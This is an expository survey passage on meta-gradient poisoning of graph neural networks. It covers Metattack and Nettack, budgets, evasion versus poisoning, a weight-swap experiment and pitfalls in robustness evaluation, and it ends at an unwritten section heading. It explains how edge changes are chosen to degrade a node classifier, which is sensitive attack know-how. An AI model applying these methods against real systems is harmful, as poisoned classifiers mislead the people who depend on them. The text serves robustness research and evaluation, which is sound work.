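# Meta-gradient poisoning of graph structure: measuring how far edge changes made before training can damage a node classifier

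## Background: learning from a graph and attacking what it learns from

Meta-gradient poisoning attacks a graph neural network (GNN) by changing the graph it learns from. A GNN computes a prediction for each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. Before training, the attacker adds or deletes a small number of edges, choosing them with a gradient that accounts for the training run that follows. The trained model then makes more mistakes across the whole graph. Most people who run these attacks are researchers who want to know how much accuracy a model loses when, say, 5% of the edges are changed in the most damaging way anyone can find.

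A node classifier predicts a class for every node of a graph when only some nodes have known labels. The usual example is a citation graph such as Cora, in which the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, the edges are 5,429 citation links, and each paper's label is one of seven topics. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained a classifier on the topics of only 20 papers per class, 140 in all, and tested its predictions on 1,000 others. During training, the classifier had access to the text and citations of those 1,000 papers but not their topics, which is called the transductive setting.

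Two matrices hold the data. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 everywhere else. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node. In Cora, each row has 1,433 entries, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary. Kipf and Welling ignored the direction of citations, so $A$ is symmetric and adding an edge changes two entries.

Edges help because papers tend to cite papers on their own topic. This tendency of linked nodes to share a class is called homophily. The usual measure, defined in *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), is the fraction of edges whose two ends have the same label. According to counts in *Open-World Lifelong Graph Learning* (2023), this is about 81% for Cora. For the other two commonly used citation graphs, Citeseer and PubMed, it is about 74% and 80%. Seven equally large topics linked at random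 would give about 14%. With homophily this strong, even a crude method such as label propagation does well. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes label propagation as a simple but effective baseline. It passes known labels along the edges to unlabelled nodes.

### What a graph convolutional network computes

Most experiments in this field use the graph convolutional network (GCN) that Kipf and Welling introduced. Each of its layers applies the rule

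$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\!\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Each row of $H^{(l)}$ is one node's representation at layer $l$, and the first layer starts from the features, $H^{(0)} = X$. The matrix $\tilde A$ is $A$ with 1s added on the diagonal to link each node to itself. $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of row sums of $\tilde A$, so its entry $\tilde d_v$ is the number of neighbours of node $v$ plus one.

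A layer first replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of that row and the neighbours' rows, where node $v$'s row has weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}$ in the sum for node $u$. It then multiplies the result by a matrix $W^{(l)}$, which is the same for every node, and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. The graph alone determines the weights in the sum, so training adjusts only $W^{(l)}$.

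The standard model has two layers. With $\hat A$ short for $\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$, it is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\hat A\,\sigma(\hat A X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\right)$$

where softmax turns each node's scores into class probabilities. Training searches for the $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss on the labelled nodes, $-\sum_{v} \ln Z_{v,c_v}$, where $c_v$ is the known class of node $v$. The loss is small when the model gives the right classes high probability.

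*Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) compares classifiers with and without access to the edges. An ordinary two-layer network that used only the features reached 56% accuracy, while a two-layer GCN, which also used the edges, reached 80%. The one-layer versions reached 53% and 71%, so a single round of averaging brings most of the gain. An attacker who edits edges is trying to reduce that gain.

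### One added edge, in numbers

In a small example, ten papers form two separate rings of five, each linked to the two beside it. Papers A, B, C, D and E form the first ring, in that order, and each has a single feature with the value +1. Every paper in the second ring has the value −1. The example omits $W$ and $\sigma$, so a layer only averages. Each paper has two neighbours, so $\tilde d = 3$ everywhere, every averaging weight is 1/3, and the values stay at +1 and −1 however many layers there are.

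Now add one edge, from A to a paper X in the other ring. For A and X, $\tilde d$ rises to 4. Paper A gives itself and X the weight 1/4, and gives B and E the weight $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 3} \approx 0.289$. Its value after one layer is

$$0.25 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 0.289 \cdot 1 + 0.25 \cdot (-1) \approx 0.58$$

B changes too, although it has the same neighbours as before. A has more links now, so the weight of A in B's average falls from 1/3 to 0.289, and B drops to 0.955. In the second layer B takes in A's altered value:

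$$\tfrac13 \cdot 0.955 + \tfrac13 \cdot 1 + 0.289 \cdot 0.577 \approx 0.82$$

| Papers | Steps from A | Before the edge | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| B and E | 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| C and D | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.985 |

B and E are two steps from X, so they pick up part of its feature. C and D are two steps from A and change by 1.5%, only because the new edge changed the weights in their neighbors' averages. In a larger ring, papers three or more steps from A would not change.

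When the weights of a two-layer GCN are fixed, adding one edge can affect predictions only in a small neighbourhood. Retraining removes that limit. If any of the affected papers has a label, the new edge changes the training loss, which alters $W$. Every node uses the same $W$, so a single edge can shift a prediction at any distance.

### Poisoning, evasion and the attacker's limits

Poisoning means changing the data before the model trains on it. Evasion means changing the input of a model that has finished training and whose weights stay fixed. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, fit both into one formula:

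$$\min_{\hat G}\ \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big)$$

Here $G$ is the clean graph, $\hat G$ is the changed graph, and $G'$ is the graph the model trains on. The model $f_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ is the attacker's loss, for instance the negative of the classification loss. The formula describes evasion when $G' = G$ and poisoning when $G' = \hat G$. Poisoning is much harder to solve because each candidate $\hat G$ produces its own trained weights.

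The same attack can score differently depending on whether the model is retrained on the changed graph. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tested Nettack, a 2018 attack on single nodes, on Cora with one change allowed per target node. It made a GCN misclassify 29.6% of the targets when the weights stayed fixed and 33.5% after retraining. Some of that difference may be noise from retraining, since ten of the 50 targets in each run were nodes the model had only just classified correctly.

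A global attack tries to lower accuracy over all test nodes, while a targeted attack tries to change the predictions for one node or a few, regardless of its effect on the rest. Other papers call global attacks "untargeted", "non-targeted" or "indiscriminate". Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that some authors instead call an attack targeted when it forces one specific wrong class, regardless of which examples it affects. An attack on a single node that accepts any wrong class is therefore targeted in the first sense but untargeted in the second. The first sense is the relevant one for measuring a model's overall accuracy.

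The attacker often does not know which model the victim will train. In the gray-box setting, the attacker has the graph, the features and the labels of the labelled nodes, but not the victim's architecture or weights. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate model, finds the edge changes that damage it, and relies on the damage carrying over to the victim's model. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), which introduced Nettack, uses a two-layer GCN with the nonlinearity between the layers removed. This surrogate computes $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^2 X W)$, which is two rounds of averaging, as in the ring example, followed by multiplication by one learned matrix. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019), which introduced the first global poisoning attack on GNNs, uses the same surrogate.

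The budget is the number of edges the attacker may add or delete. For global attacks, studies usually give it as a percentage of the edges in the clean graph. On Cora-ML, a graph of 2,810 papers, a 5% budget allows 399 changes, which the attacker can place anywhere among 3.9 million pairs of nodes.

Nettack and the 2019 attack also restrict which changes can be made. They compare the distribution of node degrees (how many nodes have one neighbour, how many have two, and so on) before and after a change, and reject the change if a statistical test detects a difference. The threshold is so strict that two samples from the same distribution would fail the test 95% of the time. Zügner and Günnemann also forbid any deletion that leaves a node without edges. Both restrictions are meant to keep a human inspector from noticing the changes.

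### The test graphs

Four graphs carry the experiments in the 2019 paper.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features per node | Classes | Changes in a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 2,879 | 7 | 399 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3,703 | 6 | 187 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 500 | 3 | 2,216 |
| PolBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | none | 2 | 835 |

The first three are citation graphs. PolBlogs is a graph of links between political blogs, and it differs from the others in two ways that matter for an edge attack. It has no node features, so a classifier can use only the edges, and its nodes have 27 neighbours on average, compared with fewer than six in the citation graphs.

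Two papers can use the same dataset name for different graphs, and an accuracy measured on one graph is not a baseline for the other. Zügner and colleagues label their Cora-ML results "Cora", but Cora is a different graph, with different node and edge counts and a different vocabulary. Citeseer has 3,327 nodes in Kipf and Welling's experiments and 2,110 in the table, because the attack papers keep only the largest connected component, the biggest set of nodes in which every node can reach every other along edges.

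These graphs are small and old, but researchers still rely on them. In their 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues use Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, plus two graphs with low homophily and one large graph. They note that many attacks and defences do not scale well to large graphs.

### From tuning hyperparameters to attacking graphs

The idea behind meta-gradients came from work on tuning hyperparameters. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training starts, such as the strength of a penalty on large weights. For a long time, people chose these settings by trial and error. Bengio (2000), in *Gradient-Based Optimization of Hyperparameters*, showed how to compute the gradient of a model-selection criterion with respect to them, so that the gradient could guide the tuning. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, extended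 this to thousands of hyperparameters at once by passing derivatives backwards through the entire training procedure.

The same calculation finds attacks if it adjusts the training data instead of a hyperparameter, and aims to damage the model instead of improving it. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, wrote the attack on a training set as an optimisation problem with the learner's own optimisation inside it. One of their examples uses a century of records of how many days a year Lake Mendota in Wisconsin stayed frozen. A regression line fitted to the original records slopes downward, a sign of warming, and they computed the smallest changes to the records that would flatten it. If the attack minimises the total size of the changes, it alters a single year. Their method needed a convex learning problem and data that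 can vary continuously, and they left discrete changes, which include adding or removing an edge, for later work.

Muñoz-González and colleagues removed the convexity requirement in 2017 by differentiating back through the training steps, which let them poison neural networks directly. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data in a spam-filtering task, error rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and to 25% for a small neural network. The training examples were still independent of one another, like emails, and the method did not deal with graphs.

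Attacks on GNNs arrived in 2018, in two papers written in parallel, and both went after single nodes. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, studied evasion. They allowed themselves to delete one edge within two steps of the target node, and that was enough to bring a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81% to about 71%. Deleting an edge at random got it only to 78.5%. (They call the attack "non-targeted", because any wrong class would do.)

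Nettack can add edges, delete edges and change features. Zügner and colleagues capped the number of changes at the target's degree plus two and retrained the GCN on the altered graph, so this was poisoning. On Cora-ML, the share of target nodes that the GCN classified correctly fell from 90% to 1%. Even when Nettack could change only five of the target's neighbours and not the target itself, the share fell to 67%. But Nettack avoids the hard part of the poisoning problem, because it picks its changes against a surrogate with fixed weights. Zügner and colleagues retrained the GCN only afterwards, to check whether the damage survived.

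Nettack is also an inefficient way to attack a whole graph. A node in Cora-ML has 5.7 neighbours on average, so degree plus two is nearly eight changes per node, and a 5% budget would cover only about 52 of the roughly 2,500 unlabelled nodes. An attacker needs edges that each spoil many predictions, and the obvious way to do this is through the shared weights $W$.

Zügner and Günnemann took that approach in 2019. They treated the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter and computed the meta-gradient, the derivative of the loss after training with respect to that matrix, which includes the graph's effect on the learned weights. The survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018) credits them with the first attack on a GNN's overall performance. Later papers call the method Metattack, and it is still used. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) uses Nettack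 and Metattack as its two representative attacks when it tests systems that combine a graph with a language model.

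## Deciding whether the test measures poisoning or evasion

A changed edge can lower a GNN's accuracy through the weights the model learns or through the inputs it predicts from. Evasion works only through the inputs, while poisoning a citation graph usually works through both. The accuracy a paper reports after poisoning does not show how much of the drop came from each.

### One graph for training and testing

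The standard benchmarks mix the effects of poisoning and evasion because they are transductive, meaning the test nodes are already in the training graph. Zügner and Günnemann reveal the labels of 10% of the nodes, which on Cora-ML means 281 papers, and measure accuracy on the other 2,529. The model uses the same adjacency matrix to learn its weights and to predict, so anyone who adds an edge before training also changes the input at prediction time.

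In the inductive setting, the test nodes are absent from the graph during training. This is the case when a classifier trained on one year's papers labels the next year's, or when a fraud detector classifies accounts opened after it was trained. Researchers can simulate this setting with an ordinary citation graph by holding nodes back. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi et al., 2025) trains on a subgraph, then adds more nodes for validation, and adds the test nodes only at the end.

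An attacker can then change the training subgraph before training and the edges of the new nodes afterwards. These two opportunities are not fully separate, because the training subgraph remains part of the final graph, and a bad edge between two training nodes is still there when the model predicts. That edge directly affects only nearby predictions, so any harm farther away comes through the model's weights.

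Most robustness research does not separate poisoning from evasion. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that Cora, Citeseer and PubMed are transductive benchmarks, and that many papers on robust graph learning adopted that setting. These include every earlier paper on adversarial training, which trains a model on graphs that an attack keeps altering.

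### Swapping weights and graphs

Two training runs are enough to pull the effects apart. One run learns weights $W$ on the clean graph $A$, and the other learns weights $\hat W$ on the poisoned graph $\hat A$. The tester then makes predictions with each set of weights on each graph, which gives four accuracies. (The hat on $\hat A$ marks the poisoned graph here, not the normalised matrix inside a GCN.)

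Zügner and Günnemann did this on Cora-ML after Metattack had changed 25% of the edges, or about 2,000 of them.

| Weights learned on | Predictions made on | What the accuracy measures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | Clean graph | Normal performance | 0.85 |
| Clean graph | Poisoned graph | Damage through the inputs alone (evasion) | 0.83 |
| Poisoned graph | Clean graph | Damage through the weights alone | 0.52 |
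| Poisoned graph | Poisoned graph | Both together, as in a transductive poisoning test | 0.49 |

Changing a quarter of the edges lowers the cleanly trained model's accuracy by two points. Training on the changed graph lowers accuracy by 33 points, even when the model makes its predictions on the clean graph. Using the changed graph for both training and prediction lowers it by 36 points, so nearly all of the damage comes from the poisoned weights. Zügner and Günnemann conclude that their attack works by disrupting training.

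The training loss depends only on the predictions for the 281 labelled papers, which helps explain how a graph can ruin the weights yet do so little harm as an input. If an attacker put all 2,000 changes on those papers, each would get about seven, more than the 5.7 neighbours an average paper has. The model would fit its weights to scrambled neighbourhoods, then apply them to all 2,529 test papers, most of which would still have their own citations intact. This is an extreme case, and Metattack need not have behaved exactly this way in the experiment, but it shows how much more the changes can damage the weights than the test inputs when a small group of nodes determines the weights used for every node.

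The 0.83 does not show that a GCN resists evasion, because Metattack selected edges for the harm they would do after retraining, not for the harm they would do under the clean weights $W$. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) ran several global attacks on a GCN and seven defences in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* and found attacks of the Metattack type unsuited to evasion. Their best evasion attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which treats each possible edge change as a probability, adjusts all the probabilities together by following the gradient, and then draws a set of changes that fits the budget.

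### What an attack on fixed weights can do

EvA is an evasion attack that uses no gradients. It starts with random candidate attacks, each a list of edges to add or delete. It runs the trained model on every altered graph and ranks the candidates by how low the accuracy falls. It keeps the best candidates and makes new ones by joining the first part of one list to the last part of another and replacing a few entries at random. It then repeats the process.

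This kind of search is practical because the weights never change, so testing a candidate takes only one pass through the model. A poisoning version would have to train a new model for every candidate. Fixed weights also let EvA, unlike a poisoning attack, search only the edges with at least one end among the attacked nodes.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared three evasion attacks, including EvA, in the transductive setting on Cora-ML. The attacks reduced a GCN's accuracy to between 58.7% and 60.8% with a 15% budget, and to between 56.1% and 57.4% with a 20% budget. These accuracies are far below the 83% in the weight-swap table, although in both cases the model had learned its weights on a clean graph.

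The two budgets are measured differently, however, which sharpens the contrast. Metattack's 25% is a share of all edges, while Akhondzadeh and colleagues count only the edges that touch an attacked node. In their main experiments, a tenth of the nodes are attacked. If edges were spread evenly, about 19% of them would touch those nodes, so a 20% budget would be roughly 4% of all edges. But the attacker can use that whole budget on the nodes whose accuracy is measured, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

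A weak attack can also make a model look more robust than it is in an evasion test. In the inductive setting on Cora-ML, again with a 15% budget, a plain genetic search left a GCN at 75.1% accuracy. Akhondzadeh and colleagues then ranked candidates by accuracy instead of by the model's loss, and this change alone lowered the GCN's accuracy to 44.4%. When they also steered the random changes towards nodes that the model still classified correctly, accuracy fell to 37.7%. PRBCD, a version of PGD that saves memory by working on a random part of the adjacency matrix at a time, left it at 52.7%.

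### A model that stores the clean graph

Gosch and colleagues formally describe a deeper problem with evasion tests on transductive benchmarks. The defender has the entire graph, including the test nodes, before the attack. After training, the attacker changes some edges, and the model predicts on the changed graph. Strictly speaking, predicting on a graph that differs from the training graph is an inductive problem, but here no new papers or citations have appeared, so every difference comes from the attacker. A model can therefore resist the attack perfectly by ignoring any differences from the training graph.

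To state this precisely, let nodes $1$ to $m$ have labels and nodes $m+1$ to $n$ be the test nodes, and let $\ell_{0/1}$ be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The number of mistakes a model $f$ makes on the clean graph $G$ is

$$\mathcal L_{0/1}(f) = \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \ell_{0/1}\big(f(G)_i,\, y_i\big)$$

Under the worst possible evasion attack it is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(f) = \max_{\tilde G \in \mathcal B(G)}\ \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \ell_{0/1}\big(f(\tilde G)_i,\, y_i\big)$$

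where $\mathcal B(G)$ is the set of graphs the attacker can reach within the budget.

Now take any GNN $f$ and build a second model $\tilde f$ that keeps a copy of $G$. Whenever someone hands $\tilde f$ a graph, it throws that graph away and runs $f$ on the copy. Its predictions are the same for every $\tilde G$, so the attacker cannot influence them. Proposition 1 follows immediately:

$$\mathcal L_{0/1}(f) = \mathcal L_{0/1}(\tilde f) = \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f)$$

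The new model is as accurate as the old one and perfectly robust.

According to Proposition 2, no amount of adversarial training can beat this. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights that make the fewest mistakes on the clean graph. For any other weights $\theta$,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)\ \ge\ \mathcal L_{0/1}(f_\theta)\ \ge\ \mathcal L_{0/1}(f_{\theta^*})\ =\ \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f_{\theta^*})$$

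The first step holds because the attacker can leave the graph unchanged, so the worst case is at least as bad as the clean one. The second step follows from the definition of $\theta^*$, and the last from Proposition 1. Ordinary training plus a stored copy of the data therefore solves the hard optimisation problem that adversarial training is meant to solve.

Neither proposition holds in the fully inductive setting, where the goal is to do well on average over new nodes. A stored graph has no row for a paper written after the model was trained.

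### How self-training leaks the clean graph

Gosch and colleagues found that a popular training recipe unintentionally had a similar effect to storing a copy of the test data, which nobody would publish as a defence.

In self-training, a first model trains on the labelled nodes and predicts pseudo-labels for the rest. A fresh model then trains on every node, using true labels where they exist and pseudo-labels elsewhere. In a transductive benchmark, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, and the first model uses the clean graph. The final model has therefore learned what a GNN would predict for each test node without an attack.

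Earlier papers had combined self-training with adversarial training and credited the gains to adversarial training. Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora normally, with adversarial training, with self-training, and with both, then attacked each version with PGD. Self-training accounted for most of the improvement in robustness. Adding adversarial training to it helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could even leave the GCN less robust than normal training did. They found the same pattern with other architectures, datasets and attack strengths.

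They also showed how far the leak can go. A GCN has fixed averaging weights, so it cannot learn to disregard its neighbours. GPRGNN, a more flexible model, first computes a representation $H$ from each node's own features and then predicts with

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k\, S^k H\Big)$$

where $S$ is the normalised adjacency matrix and training sets the coefficients $\gamma_k$. The term for $k=0$ does not involve the graph. If training pushes the other coefficients towards zero, GPRGNN turns into an MLP, a network that uses only features and that no edge change can affect.

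Gosch and colleagues gave GPRGNN pseudo-labels and trained it against an attacker who could change as many edges as the graph contains. Its accuracy on Cora stayed almost constant under severe attacks, while a GCN's accuracy fell quickly after the same training. GPRGNN had memorised which features go with which pseudo-label. By the usual measure, such a model is perfectly robust with no loss of accuracy, but it would be little use for classifying a paper that was not in the graph.

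A good score in a transductive evasion test is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, because a model that has memorised the answers can get the same score as one that handles bad edges well.

### Memorising a poisoned graph

Storing the graph doesn't help against poisoning, because the attacker has already changed the graph that the defender stores. The model $\tilde f$ would replace every input with the poisoned graph and run weights learned on it. This case is the bottom row of the weight-swap table, where accuracy is 49%.

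If a defender recovered the clean graph after training and used it for the predictions, accuracy would be 52%, based on the Cora-ML results. To get back to 85%, the defender would have to find and undo the edge changes, then retrain the classifier.

Self-training also loses its advantage, because the pseudo-labels now come from a model trained on the poisoned graph. If that model is right only half the time, so are the pseudo-labels. An MLP ignores edges, so edge changes don't affect it when it trains on features and true labels. But if it trains on a poisoned GNN's pseudo-labels, it learns the GNN's mistakes.

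Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training out of their study of defences partly because of a related concern. Adversarial training teaches the model to classify nodes correctly on every graph within a small distance of the clean graph, so it needs the clean graph to start from. A defender whose data is already poisoned can only start from the poisoned graph, and the training might then reinforce the attack.

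### Evasion edges reused as poison

Evasion attacks take much less computation than poisoning attacks, so many poisoning results come from a shortcut. The tester finds harmful edges for a model with fixed weights, puts them into the graph, and trains a new model on it. Nettack works this way. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe the shortcut as one of two general strategies for poisoning, the other being to differentiate through the training run, as Metattack does. For attacks on single nodes, they use only the shortcut, which they call common practice. They also use it for a graph of about 170,000 papers, where differentiating through training would have been harder to scale.

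The first evidence on how well this works was discouraging. Zügner and Günnemann included a baseline that takes the gradient with respect to the graph but treats the trained weights as constants, as an evasion attack would. They used it to change 5% of the edges, retrained a GCN on the altered graph, and compared the error with that caused by Meta-Self, the version of Metattack that attacks the loss on pseudo-labelled nodes.

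| Graph | Error on the clean graph | Weights treated as constant | Meta-Self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.6% | 17.2% | 24.5% |
| Citeseer | 28.5% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| PolBlogs | 6.4% | 7.8% | 22.5% |

On Citeseer the baseline did no damage. The difference between the last two columns fairly measures how much Metattack gains by accounting for the effect on the weights, at least for attacks that pick one edge at a time by its gradient.

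Mujkanovic and colleagues came to a more favourable view of transfer. They transferred edges from PGD, which can revise its early choices, and aimed it at the target model itself instead of a simplified surrogate. The transfer was surprisingly strong. It beat Metattack when Metattack's inner training used the Adam optimiser, but it was weaker than Metattack with ordinary gradient descent and Meta-PGD, their own combination of PGD with the meta-gradient. They recommend meta-gradients for poisoning because such attacks almost always beat a transfer. A transfer that does serious damage is therefore good evidence of a weakness, but a transfer may fail only because the edges suited the old weights and not the new ones.

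The clearest example of this is ProGNN, a defence that learns a cleaned-up version of the adjacency matrix along with its weights. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked ProGNN with PGD and reused the changed edges as poison, the attack worked only if they retrained the model with the same random seed. The seed fixes the random choices in training, including the initial weights. Changing it leads to different final weights, but keeping it gives the new model the same starting point, so the model presumably ends up near the weights that the attack exploited.

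The attack also damaged an ordinary GCN more when the GCN was retrained with the attacker's seed, though the difference was especially large for a tuned ProGNN. Mujkanovic and colleagues largely removed this dependence on the seed by training several models with different seeds and picking one at random for each step of the attack. The attack then keeps an edge change only if it does damage under many sets of weights. Because ProGNN is slow to train, they left out the term of its loss that takes the most computation when training these extra models, and this did not weaken the attack.

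The choice of random seeds can make an attack look more or less dangerous than it is. If the attack and the retraining use the same seed, the result overstates the threat from an attacker who does not know that seed. If they use different seeds and the attack relied on a single model, a defence can appear robust when it has only changed the weights. Zügner and Günnemann avoid depending on a single run by training every victim model ten times on each poisoned graph, for five different choices of labelled nodes.

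### Which test fits the threat

Several groups now prefer evasion tests with new nodes. In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) study attacks that add fake nodes to a graph. They train on clean data, keep the test nodes out of training (the inductive setting), and give the attacker no access to the model's architecture or weights. The Graph Robustness Benchmark uses the same rules. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also chose the inductive setting for their main results, citing the memorisation problem.

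One advantage of an evasion test is that the model has learned from good data, so a drop in accuracy reflects how it handles bad input. After poisoning, it is harder to attribute a drop to the model, because it may have learned exactly as it should from the data it was given.

A defender who watches the training accuracy can also miss the poisoning. Metattack's surrogate scores the 281 labelled papers of Cora-ML by multiplying 281 rows of averaged features, each with 2,879 entries, by a weight matrix. As long as those rows are linearly independent, some weight matrix fits any set of labels, including random ones. The model may therefore still classify nearly all of its training nodes correctly after the attacker rearranges the edges. Accuracy on labelled nodes held back from training is a better check, but a defender who has never had the clean graph does not know what accuracy to expect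 on them.

However, this is a good reason to fear poisoning and a poor reason to leave it untested. Mujkanovic and colleagues regard evasion as the more relevant attack for inductive learning and poisoning as the more relevant one for transductive learning. If a graph is complete and the user only wants labels for nodes already in it, the defender can compute every prediction as soon as training ends and keep the answers. Changing the graph after that achieves nothing, so the attacker has to act before training. Gosch and colleagues make the matching point about evasion, that robustness at test time matters most where the data can also change for innocent reasons, because only then must a model accept some changes and resist others.

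Many real systems face both evasion and poisoning. A social network gains accounts every day and might retrain its spam filter every month. Fake links added today act as evasion until the next retraining and as poison after it. The network's operators need both tests, since the result of one may not predict the result of the other.

### Working out which attack a paper measured

Papers do not always state whether they tested poisoning or evasion. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to infer the setting for some of the seven defences they examined. By their account, one of the original papers tested only evasion, three tested only poisoning, and three tested both. Two defences can therefore both be described as robust without having faced the same kind of attack. Readers can usually tell which kind a paper used from a few details.

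- **Training after the attack.** If the model trains on the altered graph, the result is about poisoning. If the experimenters train one model and then evaluate it on graphs with 1%, 5% and 10% of the edges changed, it is about evasion.
- **The place of the test nodes.** If they are in the training graph and the attack comes after training, memorisation could explain a good result. Pseudo-labels are the main warning sign, and so is any step that lets the defence consult the clean graph.
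- **The origin of the edges.** Metattack accounts for retraining. Nettack or PGD followed by retraining is normally a transfer. When the inventors of a defence write only that they used PGD, Mujkanovic and colleagues think they almost certainly computed the edges on an ordinary GCN and never attacked the defence itself.
- **The seeds.** A transfer result needs retraining with seeds that the attack did not use, preferably several.
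- **The size and meaning of the budget.** The main comparison in Mujkanovic and colleagues' study allows 5% of the edges for global evasion but 2.5% for global poisoning, so the two sets of accuracies do not show which attack is worse at equal cost.

If the code and the altered graph are available, the most reliable method is to fill in the weight-swap table, which takes one training run on each graph and four sets of predictions. Testing the clean weights on the altered graph measures evasion, and testing the poisoned weights on the clean graph measures the harm done through training.

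## Computing the gradient through training

An attacker who wants to damage the learned weights has to predict, before training, how changing an edge will affect the model. Metattack predicts this by differentiating back through every training step. Below, $A'$ is the changed adjacency matrix, and $\hat A$ is again the normalised matrix inside a GCN.

### The two levels of the problem

Written as a maximisation, the poisoning problem is

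$$\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)}\ \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta^*(A'),\, A'\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta^*(A') = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(\theta,\, A'\big)$$

The lower level, on the right, is ordinary training, in which the defender finds the weights that minimise the loss on the labelled nodes for whatever graph is given. At the upper level, the attacker chooses the graph to maximise the trained model's loss. $\Phi(A)$ is the set of graphs the attacker may produce, which must have at most $\Delta$ changed pairs, no node left without edges, and a degree distribution that passes the statistical test. The attacker's loss depends on $A'$ both through the trained weights and directly as the model's input.

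Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, also write the problem as a maximisation. Jin and colleagues minimise the negative of the loss, which is equivalent. Zügner and Günnemann minimise a negated loss in their equations, but their algorithm differentiates the loss itself and picks the largest entry. Anyone who puts the negated loss into that algorithm will select the edges that help the victim most, so the sign is worth checking in any implementation. Everything below maximises the loss.

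Finding an exact solution is infeasible, because on Cora-ML the number of ways to choose 399 pairs out of 3.9 million has more than 1,700 digits. Metattack's approximate solution is still a standard test. *GPromptShield* (2026), a defence for models that stay frozen while a small added component adapts them to a new task, uses Metattack as its gray-box poisoning attack.

### Two losses for the attacker

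The attacker would like to maximise the loss on the test nodes but does not have their labels. Zügner and Günnemann offer two substitutes.

Meta-Train uses the nodes whose labels the attacker does have, and sets the attacker's loss equal to the training loss, the cross-entropy over the set $V_L$ of labelled nodes:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{atk}} = \mathcal L_{\text{train}} = -\sum_{v \in V_L} \ln Z_{v,c_v}$$

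The argument for using the training loss is that a model with a high training error will very likely do badly on other nodes too. But a low training loss doesn't guarantee a low test loss, because the model may have overfit. Meta-Train therefore misses attacks that leave the training nodes correctly classified but badly reduce accuracy on the other nodes.

Another difficulty is that the attacker is now maximising the same loss that training minimises. The surrogate has so many weights that it can probably fit Cora-ML's 281 known labels on any graph. If so, long enough training brings the loss close to zero whatever the attacker did, and Meta-Train can work only because training stops early. It favours edge changes that leave the loss high after a fixed number of steps.

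Meta-Self uses the unlabelled nodes instead, for which the attacker lacks only the labels. The attacker trains a model on the clean graph, predicts a pseudo-label $\hat c_v$ for every node in the unlabelled set $V_U$, and maximises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{atk}} = \mathcal L_{\text{self}} = -\sum_{v \in V_U} \ln Z_{v,\hat c_v}$$

The attack uses the pseudo-labels only to score the trained model. It trains that model on the true labels alone, as the victim will.

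Some pseudo-labels are wrong, since a GCN misclassifies about one paper in six even on the clean Cora-ML graph. Pushing the model away from a wrong pseudo-label might even push it towards the right class. To test how much this matters, Zügner and Günnemann ran their attack with the true test labels, which no real attacker would have. With 5% of the edges changed, the GCN's error on Citeseer was 34.2% with true labels and 34.6% with pseudo-labels. True labels did more damage on PolBlogs (25.6% against 22.5%) and less on Cora-ML (21.0% against 24.5%). This suggests that mistaken pseudo-labels did not limit the attack at this budget. Later attacks change both the loss and the pseudo-labels.

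### Unrolling the training run

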